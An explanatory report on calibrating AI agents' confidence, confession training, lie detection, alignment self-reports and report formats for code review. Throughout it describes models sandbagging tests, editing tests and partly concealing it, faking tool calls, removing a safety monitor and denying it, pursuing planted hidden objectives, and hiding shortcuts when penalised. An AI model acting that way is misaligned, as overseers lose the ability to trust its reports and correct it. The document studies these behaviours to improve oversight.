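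Better self-prediction could also help a model do harm. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack, or trying to evade its overseers, benefits from knowing which actions will fail and expose it. Similarly, a model trying to score exactly 60% on a test of its abilities, to seem less capable than it is, would have to know which questions it could answer. If it overestimated itself, it would score below 60% and might give itself away. Overestimation therefore provides some accidental protection, which the training methods below could weaken.

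### Rewarding accurate confidence in training

Developers commonly train reasoning models with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, which rewards guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)².

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

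Both parts of the reward are necessary. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. With the Brier penalty alone, the expected reward would be −p(1 − p), which is as high at p = 0 as at p = 1. A model could then get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0%.

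Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one would again let a model earn more by giving an answer it knew was wrong. If p is the model's chance of being right, the expected reward for an honest report would be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 65%. A model with a 50% chance of being right would expect −0.19, but could get 0 by giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove that scores with a bounded penalty, such as the Brier score, can avoid this problem.

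Researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, which covered subjects including mathematics, science and trivia.

| Training | Calibration error, similar questions | AUROC, similar questions | Calibration error, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
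|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy, which was 62% with it and 63% without it. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, reducing its calibration error on similar questions from 0.37 to 0.34.

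Most of the improvement on similar questions came from the model learning how often it is right overall. Its Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but giving every answer 62% confidence would have scored about 0.24. The remaining gain came from the model telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and it is much smaller than the drop in calibration error suggests.

On unfamiliar questions, the stated confidence was still off by about 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several conflicting answers to the same question. A team that trained an agent this way on one program could not assume that 80% confidence would mean an 80% success rate on another.

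Later work has tried to make the gains carry over. *CALIBER* (2026) describes training a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. This gave the most reliable probabilities of the methods compared on two unfamiliar sets of questions. On a third set, where the models got about 5% of answers right, there was a trade-off between calibration and discrimination. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) reports that gains were largely limited to the kind of confidence judgement used in training, unless the model trained on more than one kind.

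### Predicting the task or the attempt

Agents need a different kind of training signal, one based on whether the whole attempt succeeds, because a single action in a long task often has no right answer. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained small models to state, with every action, the chance that the current attempt would succeed. The agents played text games with tasks such as finding and moving objects in a simulated house, and the reward included a score for how well each estimate matched the final result.

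In one set of experiments, the agent trained on recorded attempts at two kinds of game and a simulated shopping task. Training raised the AUROC of its confidence from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Hathidara compared the trained agent with a formula that used only the number of steps taken so far and the length of the agent's output. The formula did better in both games, but not in the shopping task.

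The number of steps is informative because successful attempts end early, while failed ones tend to run long. In live play of the household game, the untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts, but those attempts contained only 6% of its steps. An agent that lowered its confidence by a point with every action would therefore seem to predict its own success, even though an overseer could get the same information by counting steps.

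To remove this effect, Hathidara looked at the first three steps of each attempt, where the step count gives almost no information about the outcome. The agents trained in live play still did better than the untrained one, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.79 compared with 0.69. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success was 49% for the untrained agent and 56% to 66% for the trained ones.

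An agent could get such a result by recognising which tasks are hard or by recognising that a particular attempt is going badly. Hathidara separated the two by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. In the household game, training did not significantly improve the agent's ability to tell these attempts apart. The agent had instead learned to recognise, from its first action, which tasks it would probably fail. In a second game, training did help the agent distinguish attempts at the same task, but only in the first few steps.

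If the same is true of coding agents, an agent's confidence would be more useful for assigning work than for accepting it. A team could give a task to a person when the agent's initial confidence is low. But if the agent wrote three patches for the same bug, its confidence in each would be a poor guide to which one to merge.

The calibration figures in this study need the same caution as those of Damani and colleagues. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, mainly because the agent's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Hathidara notes that much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. The study also used only one training run for each version of the reward, and most of its live results come from a single small model.

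### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

What a model learns from such training also depends on how familiar the question is. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04. After training, a probe reading their internal activity reached 0.73 on topics they had not trained on.

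The researchers then asked what this confidence was measuring. They defined accuracy as the probability that a model gives to the right option. They defined consistency as how concentrated its probabilities are on any one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

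Accuracy and consistency often agree, because a model that gives the right answer every time scores high on both. They differ when a model reliably gives the same wrong answer. If a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 1% but its consistency is 0.88.

On medical questions, one model's trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and it was often high on questions that the model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The difference was that the arithmetic test closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered new specialties. When models trained on arithmetic answered medical or science questions, their confidence also followed consistency.

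Yax and colleagues compare these two signals to two ways of knowing about a person. A model can learn how often it is right on familiar topics, much as an outside observer would. It has no such record on new topics, so it can rely only on how settled its own answer is. They argue that a model's false beliefs may be as firm as its true ones, in which case nothing inside it would reveal the error.

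Confidence training could therefore fail in the cases where an independent check is most useful to an overseer. If a coding agent misunderstands an unfamiliar program the same way every time, asking it again would not expose the mistake, but a test written by someone else might.

The experiment did not let the models reason in writing, which might have helped them catch some of these errors. It also used small models and questions with fixed options. It is therefore unclear how far the result applies to large agents that can inspect files and run code.

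### Newer models and their own work

Most of these studies used small open models or commercial ones that newer versions have replaced. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't necessarily spot the ones it still makes. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally did not predict their own success better, although models in the Claude family improved somewhat.

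*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) analyses yes-or-no confidence judgements by 20 leading models on six benchmarks. It argues that these judgements show no sign that a model has specific knowledge of its own abilities. If that is right, a model's confidence may mostly reflect how hard a task looks to models in general. This could help explain why the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested so often made the same wrong predictions.

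*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Models can also be poor judges of their own output. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), cited by Kaddour and colleagues, found that models acting as judges can prefer their own answers even when those are objectively worse. An editor who asked a model to choose between its own draft and a colleague's could therefore end up with the worse one.

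Models may remain biased towards their own work even as they improve. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes increased it.

Models can be overconfident without favouring their own work, though. In a small test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had models rate each other's patches. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of working and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT had solved more of the original 100 tasks, so both models may have preferred its patches partly because they were better. Both greatly overestimated the chance that either model's patches would work.

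Epoch AI saw a similar gap in research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gain.

A general inability to handle probabilities cannot explain all this, because AI systems have become very good at forecasting world events. AFP reported in October 2026 that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines.

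To predict whether its own code patch will work, a model has to predict its own mistakes. Forecasting an election is different, because the model can look up polls and past results, and its mistakes don't affect who wins. An agent that notices a fault in its patch can usually fix it before submitting, so the faults that remain are mostly ones it missed. It therefore has to estimate its chance of success from indirect evidence, such as how often similar tasks have gone wrong, which an overseer who keeps good records also has.

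## Tests of what models report about their own conduct and alignment

Agents usually know when they have cheated, though they often don't know when a patch is broken. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents running on five models cheated on programming tasks, for example by editing a test or adding a special case that broke the specification. In 97% of the episodes, the agent's written reasoning showed that it knew what it was doing. Models varied widely in what they then told the user. Many agents disclosed the cheating only in part, calling a special case a "compatibility value" without admitting that it broke the specification.

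Ignorance cannot explain these reports, because the agents had the information and left it out. Training might fix this problem. An overseer with a complete log could also catch the omission, but some agents interfere with logs. The paper cites an investigation involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which about 7% of agents' transcripts contained faked tool calls, or false records of the agent's actions.

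### Confessions with a separate reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report their own violations. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second output, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed, analyses whether the answer followed each one, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

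A separate AI judge scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. For example, a model that earns 1 point by tricking a test and then confesses keeps that point and earns the confession reward as well. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, published by the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI used confession training 25% of the time and kept those examples apart from ordinary training on tasks.

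The judge has no answer key, so a model could try to fool it too. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty may still be the better strategy. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick, so it does better by using the trick. A false denial might also fool the confession judge half the time, but the model can instead confess and point to the line of code that cheats. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, the model does better by confessing.

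OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to judge both the main answers and the confessions. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words. The weak judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. As training went on, the judge missed more of these violations in the main answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, until it reported nearly all the violations.

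Word counts suit the method well, because even a weak judge can count the words in a sentence once the model has pointed to it. The incentive to admit a fault is weaker when a judge would rarely notice it alone and might not understand the admission. Suppose a judge would spot an omitted fault 2% of the time, but would misread and mark down an accurate admission of it 10% of the time. The model would then score higher on average by omitting the fault and confessing to something trivial. Training should therefore work best on blatant cheating and worst on subtle sabotage.

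### What the 4.4% figure counts

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran tests designed to provoke violations. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. OpenAI defines this as a share of all answers, not just those that broke the instructions.

The model may have hidden much more than 4.4% of its violations, because that figure is a share of all answers. It would have hidden 8.8% of its violations if it broke the rules in half of its answers, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the average violation rate, so readers can't calculate the share from the announcement alone. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that the model confessed to nearly 90% of violations in some hacking tests.

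OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate lying, but an overseer who relies on a clean confession is misled just as much by confusion as by a lie. The tests were also designed to provoke bad behaviour in the answer rather than lying in the confession, so they reveal less about a model that has a reason to hide something.

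OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept on a limited scale and notes that confessions reveal violations without preventing them.

### Admitting the act but not the reason

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The confessions were mostly accurate even before training when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken, where earlier it might have said it was unsure. A model that only became more thorough would improve in the same way, even if it had never been inclined to lie, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from honesty.

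Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment, giving it a reason to fail on purpose. After training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. The researchers describe most of these confessions as borderline cases. The omitted aim is what an overseer would most need to know. Anthropic makes the related point that lie detectors score only what a model asserts, but a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

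Confessions are also limited by their fixed structure. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer every question honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, can reveal such problems. The researchers gave an automated monitor the confession, the reasoning or both. Confessions improved detection in some tests, but in many others the monitor did worse with confessions than with reasoning. Several of those other tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which is not a violation and so not something a confession should list. Confessions still worked, however, when the model had written no reasoning.

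### Training a model to reveal a hidden objective

Confession training teaches a model to report on what it did in its last answer. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether training a model to admit simple errors could also make it reveal a secret objective. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 examples, two for each of 385 school-level questions. In one example the model answers correctly and then confirms that its answer was true, and in the other it answers incorrectly and then admits that its answer was false.

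They then gave the model long tasks whose instructions included a hidden objective and an order to keep it secret. In one task, the model had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. Before the training, GPT-4.1 denied having one every time. After the training, its F1 score rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. When the model had no hidden objective, it claimed to have one no more than 1% of the time.

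The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. The trained model remained just as capable of carrying out the hidden objective.

Further experiments suggest that training on trivia had such a wide effect because the model made the errors itself. In one variant, the wrong answers were already written into the conversation, and the model learned only to admit them. That model revealed no details on any task.

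The admissions also have to match what the model believes. The researchers collected difficult questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained the model to call that answer false, because this contradicted its belief even though it was correct. Training it to call the answer true restored much of the benefit. A developer who penalised sincere mistakes as lies could therefore weaken the honesty the training was meant to produce.

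The training made the model less obedient in general, which may explain part of the improvement, since the model had been told to keep its objective secret. When a user's request conflicted with the system's instructions, the model followed the system's instructions 61% of the time, down from 72% before the training. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

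A developer can avoid such side effects by leaving the working agent unchanged and training a separate copy to answer questions about the agent's transcript. Li and colleagues found that the copy detected hidden objectives almost as well but revealed fewer details, and it was more easily misled by an innocent cover story in its instructions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) similarly trains an honest reporter in a small add-on that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter cannot change the main model's behavior.

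### Traits that researchers planted

Researchers can test whether a model reports a hidden trait only if they know the trait is there, so they usually put it there themselves. How they do so limits what the result can show. Li and colleagues wrote a hidden objective into the model's instructions, where the model could read it, so the experiment tested whether the model would reveal a secret, not whether it knew its own aims. They say the results might not carry over to objectives a model acquires in training, which it may pursue without being able to describe.

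Betley and colleagues (2025) instead used training to give models a particular behaviour. According to Li and colleagues, models trained to write insecure code could say so, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure". Nothing in the model's context described the habit, so this is better evidence of self-knowledge. But the researchers knew which habit to ask about, and the models had no evident reason to hide it.

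Self-descriptions of this kind aren't dependable. In an earlier experiment, models that became harmful through further training described themselves as more harmful. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that such reports don't always match the models' behaviour, depending on the subject of the training. The paper cautions against monitoring for misalignment by self-report alone. An overseer cannot know in advance which of these trained models a naturally misaligned model would most resemble.

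To test introspection, Jack Lindsey (2025) at Anthropic added the pattern of activity for a particular concept to a model while it was running and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Models sometimes named the concept but usually did not. *Split Personality Training* counts Anthropic's introspection work as causal evidence that self-reports can depend on a model's internal states. However, noticing an artificially added concept is still far from recognising a lasting aim, which would have shaped the model's reasoning from the start.

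In *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared ways of making models honest in five settings where the models made statements they believed to be false. General training in honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Asking a model separately whether its own statement was a lie identified lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, even for models trained to lie. An overseer could likewise question a model about its report in a fresh conversation.

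Such results depend on the model believing the opposite of what it says. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to repeat it as a reflex. The researchers examined seven families of models that others had trained to have hidden traits, and for most they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A detector tested on such models may be marked wrong for missing a "lie" that wasn't one, or marked right for picking up something other than lying. The researchers therefore built 13 models and verified their hidden beliefs before testing detectors on them.

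### Penalising admissions

A developer who reads that a model cheated will want to penalise it, and this can work at first. OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* found that including a monitor of the model's written reasoning in the training reward can produce more capable and better-aligned agents if the optimisation is light.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied the penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where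 the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the rate at which the model mentioned its shortcuts stayed about the same.

If the 26% increase is a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned 89 and took 11 silently. By the end it took 126, mentioning 80 and taking 46 silently. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, but someone who tracked only the hacking words would have reported a large improvement.

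This was a single small run involving reasoning rather than confessions, but the cause would apply equally to confessions. A model can avoid a penalty that depends on what it writes by changing either its behaviour or its text, and changing the text is often easier. The ML Safety Newsletter similarly argues that using confessions to train away bad behaviour favours models that behave well, but also models that behave badly and don't confess. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's decision not to penalise written reasoning as a response to this risk.

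An overseer can still act on an admission. If an agent admits that it edited a test, the team can restore the test, reject the patch and close the loophole that allowed the edit. But the team should avoid lowering the agent's reward for admitting it. It should also avoid training several versions of a model and releasing the one that confesses least, which applies the same pressure less obviously. Penalizing violations that the team finds by other means, such as random audits, doesn't discourage admissions.

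### What follows from an admission or a clean report

Suppose an agent breaks its instructions in 1% of its answers, admits 80% of these violations, and falsely confesses to a violation in 5% of its other answers. On average, 10,000 answers would produce the following results:

| | Agent admits a violation | Agent gives a clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No violation | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
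| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 admissions, 80 are true, so the chance of a violation after an admission is about 14%. After a clean report, the chance is 20 in 9,425, or about 0.2%. An admission makes a violation 14 times as likely as before, but the admission is still probably false.

An admission lowers a reviewer's threshold for checking, because it names the instruction that the agent supposedly broke and so makes the check quicker. With a threshold of 20%, a reviewer might decide that admissions aren't worth following up. If looking at one named line takes a fifth as long as reading the whole patch, the threshold falls to 4%, and every admission is worth checking.

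False admissions weaken an admission as evidence more than missed violations do. If the agent admitted every violation, an admission would still mean only a 17% chance of a violation. Cutting false admissions from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise that chance to 62%. The reliability of clean reports, by contrast, depends almost entirely on how many violations the agent leaves out.

Both probabilities also depend on the base rate. If the same agent broke its instructions in 20% of answers, as it might in a test designed to tempt it, the chance of a violation would be 80% after an admission and 5% after a clean report. An overseer therefore can't apply these figures from a developer's stress tests to ordinary work. The overseer has to estimate the base rate and the share of violations admitted from their own cases, including a random sample of those with clean reports. At the rates in the table,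 they would have to check about 470 cases with clean reports, on average, to find one unadmitted violation.

### When "I am aligned" is evidence

The same calculation shows why an alignment claim usually carries little information. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that a system has acceptable aims. A system with acceptable aims would say "I am aligned" 99% of the time. One with harmful aims would say so 97% of the time, since the claim helps it stay in use. Odds of 9 to 1 in favour of acceptable aims become

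9 × 0.99 / 0.97 ≈ 9.2 to 1,

which raises the probability from 90% to 90.2%. A more confident or more detailed statement adds nothing if both kinds of system would make it equally often.

Honesty training could make systems with harmful aims answer differently from systems with acceptable aims. If a system with harmful aims would claim to be aligned only 10% of the time, the claim would raise the probability of acceptable aims from 90% to about 98.9%. A refusal to make the claim would be even more informative, because only 1% of systems with acceptable aims would refuse, compared with 90% of those with harmful aims. It would lower the probability of acceptable aims from 90% to about 9%.

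Before Li and colleagues trained it, GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden objective whether or not it had one, so its denial was worthless as evidence. After the training, its answer almost always differed depending on whether it had one.

Their F1 score of 0.98, however, comes from tests in which half of the transcripts involved a hidden objective. Models would get that score if they admitted to a hidden objective in 97% of the transcripts that involved one and 1% of those that didn't. At those rates, if only one system in 1,000 had a hidden objective, the F1 score would be about 0.16, and about nine in ten admissions would be false. Admissions could still be useful for deciding which systems to investigate, but not for concluding that a particular system has a hidden objective.

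It is harder to find out how often a system with harmful aims would claim to be aligned. An overseer can check claims of competence by counting outcomes, but measuring this rate would require systems that acquired harmful aims naturally and were identified without relying on their self-reports. Researchers have instead planted traits in systems, and a system that developed its aims during training might be worse at describing them or better at hiding them. Until there is evidence on this, the 10% in the example is an assumption. An overseer who is unsure whether the right figure is 10% or 97% should raise their confidence that the system is aligned by much less than the calculation for 10% suggests.

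### Failures too rare to verify by trials

Alignment claims often concern behaviour that should almost never happen. A system might put the chance that it would disable a safety check at less than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, so

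n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. A team that fully checks 100 tasks a night would need 300 nights. If one failure occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. If the checks catch only half of the failures, the team needs twice as many trials, even if it finds no failures. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no failures.

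These numbers are valid only if the trials are a fair sample of the work the system will do. Thirty thousand repetitions of ten tasks reveal little about how the system will perform on an eleventh, and a system that behaves differently when it detects a test could pass any number of trials and still be unreliable in use.

Confessions don't remove the need for so many trials. Suppose violations occur in 1 of every 10,000 answers and the agent confesses at the same rates as before. A million answers would contain 100 violations and produce about 50,000 false admissions, so only about 1 admission in 630 would be true. Reviewers would have to check every admission to find 80 violations, and the other 20 would remain among 950,000 clean reports.

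Testers can find rare failures faster by creating situations that provoke them. A thousand attempts to tempt an agent into disabling a safety check may reveal a weakness that years of ordinary work would not. If the agent disables the check in 3 of those attempts, the team has something to fix, but it still doesn't know how often the agent would fail in normal use, because that depends on how often such temptations arise.

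## Reporting formats compared on one case

AI developers' rules and European law already call for openness about what an AI system can and cannot do reliably, but they are much less specific about the form a report should take.

### What developers and the law ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced a new version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of its five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being "truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". This covers claims about conduct as well as competence. A new section on oversight comes closer to covering alignment claims. Under this section, according to the commentator Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model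 Spec* (2026), the model should make its actions legible and flag any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight.

Earlier versions gave more specific advice on hedging. The first, from May 2024, ranked a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A model with a chance q of being right averages 4q points for a confident answer, 1 + 2q for a hedged one and 2 for no answer. It should answer confidently above 50% and give no answer below that, and hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer instead loses 4 points, hedging is best between 50% and about 83%.

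A version from February 2025 gave the rule of thumb to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. For a code patch, that means whenever the doubt could change whether the reviewer checks it, but the agent may not know how much doubt that would take. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for older models.

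The October 2026 version also lets users override the principle that the model should control and communicate side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he quotes an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. A team that wants every report to list side effects can require this in the developer's instructions, which outrank a user's.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

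Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes calibration in its standards of honesty. One reason for these standards, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them "both about themselves and about the world". The constitution also asks Claude to be honest, as a conscientious professional would be, about what it did and did not do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. Like OpenAI, Anthropic warns that its models may not always live up to the document.

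Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control the safety of certain products. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must state how accurate the system was in testing and which known circumstances could affect that accuracy. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to "properly understand" its "relevant capacities and limitations", stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

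These articles require something like a track record for the whole system, but not a probability for each output. An ordinary coding agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

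### One patch, six reports

Suppose an online shop sometimes refunds customers twice when they cancel an order. A coding agent writes a 31-line patch that checks, before each refund, whether the order already has one. The agent runs the program's 212 existing tests and a new one it wrote, and they all pass. The agent estimates an 85% chance that the patch works.

The patch has a fault, though. If a customer clicks "cancel" twice within a fraction of a second, both requests can pass the check before either refund appears in the records, and the shop still pays twice. The agent did not test this case. For the reviewer, missing a fault is as bad as doing five reviews, so a patch is worth reviewing when its chance of failure is above 20%.

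| Format | The agent's report |
|---|---|
| Conversational hedge | "This should fix the double refunds, but you may want to look over the payment logic." |
| Bracketed format | "This patch is very likely (80-95%) to work." |
| Number for a defined event | "There is an 85% chance that this patch, merged unchanged, will stop the double refunds and cause no other fault that anyone finds within 30 days." |
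| Flag | "Accept" (the alternatives are "check" and "stop") |
| Account of requirements | "Met: one cancellation gives one refund (new test passed); other refunds work as before (212 tests passed). Not tested: two cancellations at once; the payment company's live system." |
| Number with a record | "85%. Of 120 earlier payment patches that this model version rated at 80-90%, 84 worked (70%)." |

### Hedging like a person

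The conversational hedge works best when the agent has no usable probability but knows roughly where a problem might be. Here it points to the payment logic, and a reviewer who checks there might find the fault, so it can help with the last of the four steps, the decision. But the reviewer cannot tell how much risk "should" and "may want to" imply, and nobody can score the report afterwards.

A model may also hedge for reasons unrelated to the patch. OpenAI says its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and overly declarative phrasing. A reviewer who had learned what a model's caveats meant might have to relearn it after such an update.

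Ulmer and colleagues nevertheless argue that models should to some degree imitate how humans express doubt, an idea they call anthropomimetic uncertainty. They cite research in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while trust in speakers who hedged held up better. Of the 53 publications they surveyed on the subject, most expressed uncertainty only as numbers, usually obtained by asking the model.

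Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found that their hedges fell far short of this ideal. The models' use of uncertainty expressions depended heavily on the conversation and the subject, and their calibration error reached 44%. Some models used confident and doubtful wording correctly, while others sounded more confident when they were wrong. Ulmer and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedged response had been wrong, about 89% of the errors would have had no hedge.

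These results show a problem with existing models, but not that more human-like hedging would solve it, because Ulmer and colleagues did not build and test a model that hedges as they propose. Any imitation would also have to be selective, since some human habits would be harmful in a report to an overseer. For example, people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, so an agent that copied them closely might describe the same patch more doubtfully to a manager than to a junior programmer.

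### Ranges, numbers and flags

The bracketed format helps with the third step, understanding the report as meant. In the experiments on readers, people misread "very likely" less often when the range was beside it. This matters most when a report is passed on, for instance from the reviewer to a manager who has never seen the official scale. But from a range of 80-95%, the reviewer learns only that the chance of failure is between 5% and 20%. A reviewer with a threshold of 20% can merge the patch on that basis, but a colleague with a threshold of 10% could not tell what to do.

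Giving a probability for a defined event helps the agent state its belief and the reader understand it. The reviewer can compare the probability with any threshold, and the team can score it 30 days later. It should refer to the patch as submitted, so that a later repair does not change the right answer. The main weakness is that a precise probability can be wrong. Here 85% implies a 15% chance of failure, so the reviewer merges the faulty patch.

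The choice of digits also affects how readers understand the number. Ulmer and colleagues explain that people treat multiples of five as approximate and other numbers as more exact. An agent that writes 86.4% would seem to have measured something, even if it had only made a rough guess.

A flag is meant to help with the decision itself. It suits a reviewer with little time, and software can apply the checking threshold more consistently than a tired person. "Accept" is the right flag for a 15% chance of failure at this threshold, but it leaves out the number and how close it was to the threshold.

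It also assumes one overseer's costs. Suppose a check costs 1 and catches half of all faults, and a missed fault costs 5. The team can also stop the agent and have a person write a fault-free fix, which costs 2.5. If the chance of failure is f, accepting a patch costs 5f on average, checking it costs 1 + 2.5f, and stopping costs 2.5. The team should therefore accept a patch when f is below 40%, check it when f is between 40% and 60%, and stop the agent when f is above 60%. For a second team, whose missed faults cost 20, the cut-offs fall to 10% and 15%. If a patch has a 30% chance of failure, the first team should accept it and the second should stop the agent.

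### Requirements and track records

The account of requirements, which is similar to a confession, helps the agent say what it knows and the reviewer decide what to do. In this case, it is the only format that leads the reviewer directly to the fault. The reviewer sees that the agent did not test two cancellations at once, looks at that part of the code, and finds the fault within a few minutes.

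An account like this includes only what the agent thought of. If the agent had never considered two cancellations at once, it might have marked every refund requirement "met", and the report would have been more reassuring than a vague hedge. The team can reduce this risk by writing its own list for payment code, including repeated requests, partial refunds and lost connections. The agent then has to mark each item "met", "missed" or "not tested" and cite the evidence.

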